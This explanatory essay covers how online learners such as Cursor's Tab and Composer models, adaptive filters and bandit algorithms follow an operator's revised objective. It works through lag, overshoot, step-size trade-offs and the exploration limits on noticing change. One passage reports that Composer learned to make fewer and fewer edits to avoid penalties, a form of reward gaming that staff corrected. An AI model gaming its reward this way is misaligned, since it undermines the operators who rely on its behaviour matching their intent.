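# How quickly online learning systems follow an operator's change of objective

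## What it means for a learning system to follow a changed objective

An *online learner* is a machine-learning system that keeps training on new data while in use, whereas most systems finish learning before anyone uses them. Training changes the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The system's *operator*, the person or organisation that runs it, sets the *objective*, which is the quantity that training is meant to increase, usually a reward or a weighted sum of rewards. Operators sometimes revise the objective because a reward encouraged the wrong thing or because the law or the product changed. The revision itself does not change the parameters. Behaviour changes only as later training updates accumulate, so it lags behind the new objective and may overshoot or stop short of what the operator wanted.

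Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains some of its models this way. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise shows nothing.

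Suppose users now complain that the suggestions distract them, and Cursor decides to raise the threshold to 40%. It needs to change only two numbers, to 0.6 and −0.4, and the average becomes p − 0.4. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance earned 0.05 on average under the old numbers and loses 0.10 under the new ones. The model still shows it, because its parameters reflect the old threshold. They won't change until Cursor has collected users' reactions, scored them with the new numbers and computed an update, which will probably move the threshold only part of the way.

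### Converging and tracking

Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, define an online learner as a rule that turns the previous parameters and the newest data into new parameters. The best-known such rule is stochastic gradient descent:

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − μ∇Q(wᵢ₋₁; xᵢ)

Here wᵢ stands for the parameters after update i, and xᵢ for the data that arrive at that moment. Q is a loss, which is low where the objective is high (for a reward, the loss is the reward with its sign reversed), and ∇Q is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The *step size* μ, also called the learning rate, sets how far one update moves the parameters. Vlaski and colleagues also give the best parameters a subscript i, because these may change over time.

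If the objective does not change, the learner can aim for *convergence*, settling ever closer to the best solution. The usual method is to shrink the step size towards zero. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that many deployed reinforcement learners should never stop learning, point out that once the step size reaches zero, the system's parameters are fixed for good. If an operator edits the reward after that, the system does not respond.

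*Tracking* means staying close to a best solution that keeps moving, and it requires a step size that stays above zero. Each update uses a limited sample of data, and the resulting noise keeps the parameters fluctuating around the best values. Tracking can still be the better choice even when the problem doesn't change. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver showed that a tracking learner can beat any converging one on a small fixed problem they designed, and they found the same advantage in computer Go.

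*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds a learner's total error with three terms, which come from a bad starting point, noise, and lag behind a moving target. Larger steps reduce the starting and lag terms but increase the noise term. A single change to the reward mainly affects the starting term, because parameters that were nearly ideal for the old reward are a poor starting point for the new one, and the error has to decay again. An operator who adjusts the reward every few days creates a moving target, which contributes to the lag term.

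### Reading the response off a curve

In this example, which uses invented figures, Tab shows a suggestion at 42% of typing pauses when Cursor changes the reward. The share stays at 42% for four hours, until the first checkpoint (a saved version of a model's parameters) trained on the new reward goes live. It then falls, passing 32% at hour 9 and reaching a low of 18% at hour 16, before rising again and staying close to 22% from hour 26. The best possible share under the new reward would be 20%.

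The *lag* is the delay between the change of objective and the matching change in behaviour. Behaviour shifts gradually, so measuring the lag requires choosing an endpoint. A common choice is the moment when half of the eventual change has happened, which gives a lag of nine hours here.

*Overshoot* is movement past the new target before coming back to it. The curve dips to 18% when the target is 20%. Engineers usually measure the excess from the final value. *Step response specifications*, a textbook chapter on control engineering from Toronto Metropolitan University, expresses it as a percentage of that final value for a response that starts from zero. For a response that starts elsewhere, the natural equivalent is to divide by the total change, which gives 4 points out of 20, or 20%.

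The *settling time* is the time until behaviour stays within a stated distance of its final value. The same chapter sets that distance at 5% or 2%. Five per cent of a 20-point change is one point, so this curve settles at hour 26, when it begins to stay between 21% and 23%. The choice of band matters a good deal with a noisy learner. If the suggestion rate changes by half a point from one checkpoint to the next, it never settles by the 2% standard, which allows 0.4 points either side.

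The *steady-state error* is the gap from the new target that persists however long training continues. Here it is two points. A learner can respond quickly and settle soon but still miss the target, and an operator who watches only how fast the curve moves will not notice. A faster response also tends to worsen the other measures. Control-engineering slides from Portland State University associate a fast response with a large overshoot and a small margin of stability.

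### One round of training, and three delays

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training cycle of Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Software on users' machines records how they respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions, condenses them into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's parameters. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the new checkpoint has not become worse in some unexpected way. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts the next round with users' reactions to it. One round takes about five hours. For Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took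 1.5 to 2 hours, according to the 2025 post.

The rounds have to follow one another closely because of the training method. Cursor uses policy gradients, in which the model varies its actions at random and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The gradient calculation is exact only for data that the current model produced. After an update, the existing data comes from the old model, and Cursor can get fresh data only by deploying the new one to users.

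Once an objective needs revising, three successive delays pass before users see the revision's full effect. The operator has to notice the need, the learner has to learn the revised objective, and the operator has to deploy the resulting checkpoint.

Noticing a problem depends on monitoring, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Cursor changed Composer's reward after staff saw that the model was making fewer and fewer edits to avoid penalties for bad ones. The company did not publish how long the decline had lasted by then. An operator also can't notice a problem from feedback until the feedback arrives. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. The operator would then learn of a problem later, though from a judgement on the finished work. Measuring the lag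 from when the reward changed leaves out the time it took to notice the problem.

Learning time is the number of updates multiplied by the length of a round. If a new threshold took twenty updates to learn, Tab would need 30 to 40 hours and Composer about four days. Cursor has not said how many updates a change of reward takes, and the number surely varies with the change.

Deployment adds a delay to every round of Cursor's loop, because the next batch of data can't be collected until the updated model is deployed. If an operator instead finishes training a model before releasing it, the delay occurs only once, at the end. In Cursor's loop, an extra hour of safety tests per round would add twenty hours to a correction that takes twenty updates. That gives an operator in a hurry a reason to cut the tests when the model's behaviour is changing fastest.

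The delay also depends on when in a round the reward changes. If Cursor revises the reward just after scoring a batch, the change misses that round, and if rounds run strictly in sequence, the first Composer checkpoint to reflect it could arrive almost ten hours later. Rescoring the batch would recover some of this time. The current model produced those sessions, so they remain valid for training on the new reward if the logs contain whatever it measures.

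### Which systems learn in use

Cursor presented its approach to Tab as unusual. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and gave users a new model only in a named release every few months. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), likewise treats static training as the norm for language models, and contrasts it with work on *continual alignment*, which updates a model as preferences and safety constraints drift. For a chat model on a release schedule, the lag after a change of objective is mostly the wait for the next release, and the curve is flat between releases.

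Even Composer does only part of its learning while in use. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. Staff also watch that training and occasionally add rewards when an unwanted habit appears, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments. These added rewards change the objective during training, and users never see the intermediate behaviour.

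Other companies are building similar loops. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) summarises a 2026 talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the start-up Trajectory. Trajectory trains agents on records of their real work and names the AI companies Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as early customers. Malde called the present stage "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrive all the time but the updates still run in offline batches, after which the company uploads the model again. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source framework that reproduces a Tab-style cycle of receiving feedback, training and sending back new parameters.

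The practice is older outside language models. Behdin and colleagues describe the system that Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced in 2021 to match drivers with riders. It updates its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches, and Lyft credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Recommender systems are also well suited to the practice because every click or skipped video is feedback, and some operators train them on live data. But Behdin and colleagues complain that many systems with reliable feedback of this kind still run on fixed policies.

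Cursor's published timings of two hours in September 2025 and five hours in March 2026 may already be out of date. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX had exercised an option to buy Cursor and had trained its own Grok 4.5 model alongside the company.

A system can also follow corrections without learning in this sense. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a tool that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into written rules and automatic checks, without changing the model's parameters. These rules can take effect on the next task, but they cover only what someone has put into words, whereas a reward also shapes behaviour that nobody has described.

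### Changes in the world and changes of objective

Tab's best behaviour can change because programmers adopt a new library, which makes suggestions they used to accept useless, or because Cursor edits the reward. The learning algorithm gets no notice of a new library and has to infer the change from a run of rejections. Cursor, as the operator, knows the hour of its own edit and the exact new formula. An *announced change* is a revision whose time, and possibly content, the operator passes on to the learning algorithm.

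A change of objective is announced to the learner only if the training loop provides for it, even when the operator has planned the change for weeks. Without such a provision, the algorithm receives 0.6 for an accepted suggestion where it used to receive 0.75, and from these numbers alone it cannot distinguish a new policy at Cursor from a change in users' mood.

Most of the theory deals with changes in the world rather than in the objective. Adaptive filters, which supplied much of the mathematics, were developed for problems such as cancelling the echo on a telephone line, where conditions drift without notice. Reinforcement learning neglected revised goals for a different reason. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, includes the reward function in the definition of the problem, and a policy is optimal only relative to that function. Changing the reward formally creates a new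 problem, to which the old guarantees don't apply. Behdin and colleagues list "evolving goals" among four reasons why a deployed system should keep learning, and they remark that people usually impose such changes. But they don't rate evolving goals as the main reason in any of their three case studies (Tab, Lyft, and robots that move from simulation to the real world).

The standard model of a moving target also describes changes in the world better than changes made by an operator. Vlaski and colleagues model the best solution as a random walk, with a small random displacement at every step and a single limit on the average squared size of the displacements. Tastes might change this way, but an operator tends to leave a reward alone for weeks and then change it all at once. A limit large enough to cover that jump would allow a jump of the same size at every step, so the resulting guarantee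 would be far too pessimistic. It makes more sense to restart the analysis at each revision, with the jump as the new starting error.

With that adjustment, the older results still apply, because an update rule depends only on the gradient and not on what changed it. Those results describe what happens when an operator changes the reward and does nothing else. An operator who announces the change can also take larger steps for a while, rescore recent sessions, or discard running averages from the old objective. Even after an announcement, the learner needs new data to determine which behaviour now earns the most reward.

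## The trade-off between fast response and steady behaviour in adaptive filters

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published what became the standard rule for adaptive filters. Such a filter predicts a signal as a weighted sum of its inputs. On a telephone line, for instance, it predicts the echo from the last fraction of a second of speech, so that the equipment can subtract it. After each sample the rule corrects the weights in proportion to the error. Engineers call it the *least-mean-squares* (LMS) algorithm, and Mathews and Xie (1993), in *A Stochastic Gradient Adaptive Filter with Gradient Adaptive Step Size*, write it in two lines:

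e = d − w·x

new w = old w + μ e x

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, d the output the filter should have produced, and e the error. This update rule is stochastic gradient descent on the squared error, and it is simple enough that we can calculate how the step size μ trades lag against noise.

### One parameter and a sudden jump

If the input is always 1, the filter has a single weight, which is just a running estimate of the quantity it observes:

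new estimate = old estimate + μ(observation − old estimate)

If the true value jumps and then stays constant, each update closes a fraction μ of the remaining gap, ignoring noise, so (1−μ)^t of the original gap remains after t updates. With μ = 0.01, the filter closes half the gap in 69 updates and 95% in about 300.

Real observations also scatter around the true value, with variance σ². Each update multiplies the old fluctuation in the estimate by 1−μ and adds new noise with weight μ. Once the variance v of the estimate stops changing, it satisfies v = (1−μ)²v + μ²σ², which gives v = μσ²/(2−μ). This is close to μσ²/2 when the step size μ is small.

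| Step size μ | Updates to close half the jump | Updates to close 95% | Typical fluctuation, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 58% |

Responding ten times as fast costs roughly ten times the variance, or about three times the typical fluctuation.

Whether that matters depends on how close the estimate sits to a decision. Take a learner much simpler than Cursor's Tab, which keeps one running estimate of what a certain kind of suggestion earns and shows the suggestion while the estimate is above zero. As in the previous section's example, users accept 30% of these suggestions, so raising the threshold to 40% lowers the average reward from 0.05 to −0.10. The estimate crosses zero after a third of the jump. That takes 41 updates at μ = 0.01 and only 4 at μ = 0.1. But each single reward is either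 0.6 or −0.4, so σ is about 0.46. At μ = 0.1 the settled estimate fluctuates by about 0.105 around −0.10, and at roughly one update in six it is back above zero and the unwanted suggestion reappears. At μ = 0.01 this happens about once in a thousand updates. (The calculation assumes that reactions keep arriving while the suggestion is hidden, which the next section questions.)

### A target that drifts

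Now let the true value take a small random step before every observation, with variance q. The estimate is always somewhat out of date, and the equation for its error variance gains a term: v = (1−μ)²v + μ²σ² + q. For small μ the solution is

v ≈ μσ²/2 + q/(2μ)

As the step size μ increases, the noise term grows and the lag term shrinks. Their sum is smallest at μ = √q/σ, where the two terms are equal and the total is σ√q.

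Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, derived the trade-off for filters with many weights. They measured "misadjustment", the excess error relative to the best possible filter. One part comes from noise in the gradient and is proportional to the speed of adaptation. The other comes from lag and is inversely proportional to speed. Total misadjustment is lowest at the speed where the two parts are equal. Both parts grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a larger filter has the same best speed but more error at that speed.

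The split doesn't depend on the details of LMS. In *A Unified Approach to the Steady-State and Tracking Analyses of Adaptive Filters*, Yousef and Sayed (2001) analysed a family of update rules with one equation. For each rule, drift added one separate term to the equation for a fixed target, so they could obtain the tracking results almost by inspection. They assumed that the target drifts as a random walk, and a different kind of drift can change the conclusion. *Tracking Capabilities of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (1990) examines a communication channel whose gain varies. Depending on the size and speed of the variation, the total error either has a minimum at some step size or rises steadily with the step size μ. In the second case, the error is lowest when the filter barely adapts, because tracking the variation increases the error from noise by more than it reduces the error from lag.

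Where a best step size exists, the error variance rises only slightly near it. A step size k times too large or too small multiplies the error variance by (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of two and about 5 for a factor of ten. This is useful to an operator because the best step size for tracking ordinary drift is often far too small to follow a revised objective quickly. Suppose the value of the suggestion drifts by about 0.001 per observation as users' tastes change. With σ = 0.46, the best step size is 0.0022, and after an edit to the reward the estimate needs 318 updates to get halfway to its new value and about 1,370 to cover 95% of the distance. Doubling the step size would halve both figures and raise the error variance under ordinary drift by a quarter.

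Larger batches don't remove the trade-off. If each update averages 100 observations, the noise variance per update falls to σ²/100, but the target drifts for 100 times as long between updates. The best step per update is then 100 times larger, so the response per observation stays the same, at least while the step remains well below 1.

### Many parameters and the directions that follow last

A filter with many weights has many response times. They depend on the matrix R, the average of x times its own transpose. Each eigenvector of R is a combination of weights, or direction, and its eigenvalue λ is the average squared size of the input along it. Each update multiplies the average error in that direction by 1−μλ, so the error decays with a time constant of 1/(μλ) updates. The filter responds slowly along directions that the data rarely excite, because their λ is small.

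Raising μ speeds up the slow directions, but it soon reaches a limit. If μ exceeds 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue, each correction in the strongest direction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the weights diverge. That limit applies only to the average error. To keep the squared error bounded too, Mathews and Xie restrict μ to below 2/(3 tr R), where tr R is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Within that range, the number of updates the slowest direction needs to get halfway is always greater than the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Delayed feedback tightens the limits further, and momentum also changes them, as a later section explains.

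How much this matters for a given revision depends on the direction of the change. Flores and Widrow (2004), in *Assesment of the efficiency of the LMS algorithm based on spectral information*, compared the total excess error of LMS over the whole response with that of an idealised algorithm that uses R to give every direction the same speed. In one simulation the eigenvalue ratio was 5,709, yet LMS accumulated only half as much error as the idealised algorithm, because the gap between the starting weights and the best ones lay mostly in strongly excited directions. In another the ratio was only 75, but LMS accumulated more than seven times as much error as the idealised algorithm because the gap lay in weakly excited directions. Their approximation, which needs only the spectrum of the input and that of the gap, predicted both results to within a few per cent.

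For an operator, the gap is the difference between the best behaviour under the old objective and the best under the new one. Suppose the operator changes the objective for suggestions in one programming language, which supplies 1% of the data and has its own weight. At a step size of μ = 0.01, that weight needs 69 observations from the language to get halfway to its new value, which takes about 6,900 updates. The overall suggestion rate will have settled long before then, so an operator who watches only the average will declare the change complete too early.

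### Why a decaying step size cannot track

A plain average of everything observed so far is also an online learner. Its step size is 1/t at observation t, and for a fixed target it beats any constant step because its noise variance, σ²/t, falls towards zero. But the shrinking step size makes it slow to follow a jump in the target. If the average contains n old observations, then after m new ones the old value still has weight n/(n+m). The estimate gets halfway to the new value when m = n and covers 95% of the distance when m = 19n. A learner that trained on the old objective for a month would therefore need another month of data to get halfway and more than a year and a half to cover 95%. With a constant step size, the lag does not depend on how long the old objective was in force.

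With a step size that decays more slowly, as 1/√t, the response still slows as observations accumulate. After n observations, getting halfway to a new target takes about 0.69√n updates, which is 69 after 10,000 observations and 690 after a million. If the operator announces the change, restarting the average works because it discards the old observations and resets the step size to 1.

Sutton and colleagues showed that tracking can beat convergence even on a fixed problem, and Koop (2008) gives the details in *Investigating Experience*. An agent wanders at random around a ring of twenty states, half of it black and half white. It sometimes looks at the colour, and it uses a single parameter to predict the probability of seeing black. The best constant prediction is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. A tracking agent that looked on 80% of steps reduced the loss to 0.10, because an agent that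 has just seen black is probably still in the black half. When it looked on only 20% of steps, the best loss was 0.45.

The ring never changes, but the best value of the parameter does, because one parameter can't describe all twenty states. The same difficulty occurs on a larger scale in Go. On a 5×5 board, Koop compared a program that had learned from 250,000 games against itself with one that started each game untrained and played 10,000 practice games before every move. The second program won between 62.5% and 86.5% of the games, depending on how detailed a board description both programs used, and it needed less than half the computing time.

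A model that is small relative to its environment may benefit from a large step size even if its objective never changes. The large step size also makes it follow revisions to the objective quickly, but it overwrites what the model learned earlier quickly too. Koop reports a remedy that David Silver tested on a larger Go program, with one set of weights for lasting knowledge and another for the current game. Against a weak setting of the program GnuGo, the lasting weights alone won 5% of games, the short-term weights alone 18%, and the two together 32%.

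### Choosing the step size, and learning it

Engineers often set the speed of a filter through a *forgetting factor*, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the weight of every old observation at each step. For the one-parameter estimate, this is equivalent to choosing μ. A forgetting factor of 0.99 corresponds to μ = 0.01 and an effective memory of about 100 observations.

The influence of old observations can also fade with time alone, even without new ones to replace them. Koop added such a decay to the agent on the ring, shrinking its parameter towards zero at every step. This did not help when the agent looked often, but it did when the agent looked on only 20% of steps. Koop points out that the benefit was partly a coincidence, because a parameter of zero gave the best constant prediction. In general, this kind of decay returns the learner from its old behaviour to a default, and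 the learner still needs new data to find the behaviour that the revised objective rewards.

The *Kalman filter* recalculates its step size at each observation. For one drifting quantity, it stores an estimate and the variance P of the estimate's error. When an observation arrives, the filter first adds q, the variance of the target's drift between observations, to P. It then computes the step size K = P/(P + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the observation noise, and moves the estimate a fraction K of the way to the observation. Finally, it multiplies P by 1−K because the observation has reduced the uncertainty. K initially falls like the step size of a plain average, then levels off near √q/σ, the best constant step size.

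To handle an announced change, the operator adds the expected squared size of the jump to P. The step size rises at once, then falls again as evidence accumulates. In the suggestion example with a drift of 0.001, a jump of about 0.15 raises the step size from 0.0022 to 0.1. The estimate then gets halfway to the new value in 10 updates instead of 318, and 95% of the way in about 170 instead of 1,370. In this case, Cursor could even correct the estimate without any new data by subtracting 0.15 from it, because the revision lowers the reward by 0.15 whether or not the user accepts.

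Phua and Fitch (2007), in *Tracking Value Function Dynamics to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same filter to reinforcement learning. A learner's estimates of future reward have to change as its behaviour improves. Phua and Fitch tracked these estimates as a random walk, which sped up learning. The method's weakness is that it needs values for q and σ², and few operators know either.

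Mathews and Xie's method uses the filter's errors to adjust its step size. The step size increases when two successive errors on similar inputs have the same sign, because the filter is probably lagging, and decreases when the signs alternate, because the filter is probably reacting to noise. Their analysis shows that, with small enough adjustments, the method can get arbitrarily close to the best fixed step size even when the rate of drift is unknown, though smaller adjustments take longer.

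Sutton (1992) had already used a similar idea to give every input its own step size in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*. His algorithm, IDBD, keeps a fading record of each weight's recent changes. It increases a weight's step size when the current error would move the weight in the same direction as those changes, and decreases the step size when the error would move it the opposite way. On some drifting tasks, IDBD found the best possible step sizes. Having separate step sizes partly solves the problem of slow directions, because a weight with a weak or rare input can have a large step size while the others keep small ones.

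However, IDBD itself takes time to adapt. Koop tested it on the ring with starting step sizes from 0.1 to 10, and the step size always settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that worked best in fixed-step trials. (The scale differs from that of LMS because the prediction passes through an S-shaped function.) But from the smallest starting value, reaching that range took around 500,000 observations. Faster adjustment made the step size wander between 3.2 and 7.4. A learner can use IDBD to detect that its objective changes often, but the method is too slow to help with the first revision.

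Popular optimisers such as Adam also give each weight its own step size, by dividing the gradient by its recent typical size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) calls this normalisation a heuristic, because it is not designed to reduce the prediction error, and finds that IDBD beats Adam on two tracking tasks. *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026), however, reports a test in which Adam tracked drifting parameters more closely than the other optimisers compared. The test used a step size equal to the square root of a measure of the drift, which resembles the √q in the LMS formula. It also kept Adam's averaging of past gradients short, and the usual setting of 0.9 made predictions worse. The two results are compatible if Adam tracks well only when someone has tuned it for the drift.

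*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) presents FADE, a method that learns a separate decay rate for each weight. In one test, only five of twenty inputs matter, and every 20 steps the correct weight of one of those five changes sign. These sudden reversals resemble an operator's revisions more than a random walk does. Without noise, the average squared error was 3.63 for plain gradient descent, 1.65 with FADE, 1.49 with IDBD and 1.25 with FADE and IDBD together. FADE gave the relevant weights a memory of about 50 steps and the irrelevant ones almost none.

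Another of their tests is even more like a change of objective. A network classifies images of handwritten characters, and every 2,500 images the experimenters shuffle all 47 labels, which changes the correct answers but not the inputs. Over 2,000 shuffles, plain gradient descent averaged 26% accuracy, the best earlier method 61%, and FADE, applied only to the last layer, 81%. A fixed decay rate on the last layer reached 80%, but only with the right setting. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing which part of the network to decay, and learning the rate mainly removed the need to tune it.

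A system can also avoid choosing a single step size by running several learners in parallel. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) gives each learner twice the step size of the one before and uses another algorithm to shift weight to whichever is doing best. One learner is always within a factor of two of the ideal step size, so in the one-parameter model its error variance is at most 25% higher than with the ideal step size. Ten learners cover every step size from 0.001 to 0.5. Running ten takes little compute for a small filter, but an operator of a large language model would have to train ten copies.

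### Noise and real change in human feedback

In an echo canceller, σ² comes from electrical noise and background sound, and q from changes in the line. When people supply the feedback, σ² is the variation in one person's answers to the same question, plus disagreement between people, and q is the rate at which their views change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected data relevant to both. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

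Participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features favoured different options. For a yes-or-no answer, those rates correspond to a variance of about 0.06 to 0.16. If views drifted equally fast on all questions, the best step size for the easy comparisons would be about 1.7 times that for the hard ones. A single step size for all feedback is therefore a compromise even among questions of the same kind.

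Repeating questions at different intervals can separate drift (q) from noise (σ²). In the random-walk model, the mean squared difference between two answers given a time Δ apart is 2σ² + qΔ. Disagreement within a session is therefore mostly noise, and any growth in disagreement over longer intervals is drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between the models fell as the interval grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Over two weeks, most of the inconsistency seems to act like noise, which favours a small step size. The 153 least consistent people are a partial exception, since models trained on their answers from one session became less accurate over later sessions in three of four tests. Views may also change much more over months than they did in this study.

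Even with exact values of q and σ², we would not know which changes a system should follow. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what they really thought, or may have been tired and taken a short cut. In the first case the system should follow the later answers, and in the second it should probably keep to the earlier ones. A filter cannot distinguish the two cases, because both produce a lasting shift in the data and it separates drift from noise only by whether a shift lasts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

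An operator's revision of the objective is unambiguous, but if it reaches the learner only through the same reward as users' reactions, the learner follows it at the speed suited to those noisy reactions. A system that estimates the chance of acceptance separately can keep a small step size for the estimate and apply a new threshold to it immediately. A policy-gradient model like Tab lacks this separation because the same parameters encode both what users tend to accept and how readily the model makes a suggestion.

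## Why a well-settled learner is slow to notice a change

The one-parameter learner of the previous section kept receiving users' reactions even while it hid a suggestion. In practice, users can't accept or reject a suggestion they don't see, so the estimate stops changing once the learner hides it. Suppose Cursor raises the threshold to 40% and the learner stops showing suggestions that users accept 30% of the time. A month later, Cursor goes back to 25%. Showing one of these suggestions would again earn 0.05 on average, more than the 0 for showing nothing. But the learner doesn't show them, so it keeps receiving 0 and its estimate stays below zero indefinitely.

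The first revision lowered the reward for an action the learner was taking, so the next rewards it received reflected the change. The second raised the reward for an action the learner had stopped taking, and none of the data it now collects show that increase.

### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces K machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payoffs and plays one of them in each of T rounds. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015) explain in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* that in every version of the problem, the player observes only the payoff of the selected arm. An echo canceller doesn't have this limitation, because the echo reaches it whatever its weights are.

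*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always taking the action that is best at the moment. If the best action has an average reward of 0.5 and the learner takes one with an average of 0.4 two hundred times, its regret is 20. Computing regret requires the true averages, so researchers measure it in simulations or prove bounds on it. An operator can't compute it directly from a deployed system's logs.

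A learner that always plays the arm with the best average so far can abandon a good arm after a few unlucky results. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules prevent this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The most popular, UCB-1, plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(ξ log t / N)

where t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and ξ is a constant, often ½. (Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and logarithms are natural.) An arm whose average is lower by a gap Δ gets another try whenever its bonus exceeds roughly Δ, so by round t it has had about ξ log t/Δ² tries. Each try costs Δ, which makes the regret about ξ log t/Δ for each inferior arm. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best achievable when the arms never change.

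The logarithm also makes the tries increasingly rare. With two arms worth 0.5 and 0.4 and ξ = ½, UCB-1 tries the worse arm about once every 40 rounds near round 3,000, and about once every 16,000 rounds near round one million. The longer conditions have been stable, the longer an improvement in the worse arm can go unnoticed.

### The trade-off between stable and changing conditions

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, isolates the effect by removing all noise. The usual arm always pays ½ and the neglected arm pays ½ − g. At some unknown moment the neglected arm rises to ½ + g, and a single look is then enough to reveal it. Suppose the learner looks with probability p in each round. If nothing changes, the looks cost gpT over the whole run. If the arm improves, the next look comes after 1/p rounds on average, and each round of waiting costs g, for a total of g/p. The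 product of the two costs is g²T whatever the value of p. For g = 0.1 and a million rounds, the options are:

| Chance of a look in each round | Reward lost to looking if nothing changes | Average wait after an improvement | Reward lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 rounds | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 rounds | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 rounds | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 rounds | 10,000 |

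Zhang proves that no schedule of checks can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor, even if the learner knows in advance how large the improvement would be.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, had established the same kind of limit for noisy rewards. Their Theorem 13 concerns any policy at all. Let R be the policy's expected regret over T rounds when nothing changes, and pick an arm that is not the best. If that arm becomes the best for one stretch of the run, at a time chosen at random, the policy's expected regret is at least

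C·T/R

The constant C is proportional to δ × gap/α. Here δ is how much the improved arm beats the old best one, and the gap is how far it used to fall short. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the arm's old and new reward distributions, α, measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides on average. The theorem applies when the policy's expected number of plays of the arm in the stable case is between about 7/α and T/(4α).

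The proof compares the stable run with one that contains the change:

1. Divide the run into periods of τ rounds and improve the neglected arm in only one of them.
2. If the policy plays that arm n times in the whole stable run, an average period contains nτ/T of those plays.
3. The evidence available during the improved period is therefore about αnτ/T. While this stays around 1 or below, the policy cannot reliably tell the improved period from an ordinary one, so it mostly acts as it would have done without the change.
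4. The longest period for which this holds is about T/(αn) rounds. The policy loses δ in most of them, or about δT/(αn) in total.
5. Each of the n plays in the stable run cost the gap, so n is at most R/gap. Substituting this gives the bound.

A policy with logarithmic regret in stable conditions, such as UCB-1, therefore has regret of at least order T/log T under some hidden change. No policy can keep both its regret in stable conditions and its worst regret under a hidden change below order √T, because the two multiply to at least C·T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, UCB-1 has a regret of about 14 if nothing changes and at least 72,000 under the worst hidden change. A policy that balances the two has a regret of about 1,000 in either case.

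This worst-case result guarantees that a badly timed change exists for each policy, but a particular change may do far less damage.

### Forgetting on purpose

Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that discard old data. *Discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006, applies a forgetting factor γ to past observations, as an adaptive filter does. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. Forgetting keeps estimates current in both filters and bandits, but in a bandit it also revives exploration. As old plays of a neglected arm drop out of the window, its count N falls and its bonus grows until the learner tries it again.

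The window length is chosen using their bound on the number of times the learner plays a wrong arm. One term in the bound is proportional to T log τ/τ, because the learner must test the inferior arms again in every window. Another is τ times the number of changes Υ, because the window still contains outdated rewards for up to τ rounds after each change. Balancing these terms gives τ = 2√(T log T/Υ) and a regret of order √(ΥT log T). For a million rounds and one change, the window is about 7,400 rounds long and the regret is about 3,700, again ignoring constants. The matching choice for discounted UCB is γ = 1 − ¼√(Υ/T), with regret of order √(ΥT) log T. Both rules come within a logarithmic factor of the √T limit.

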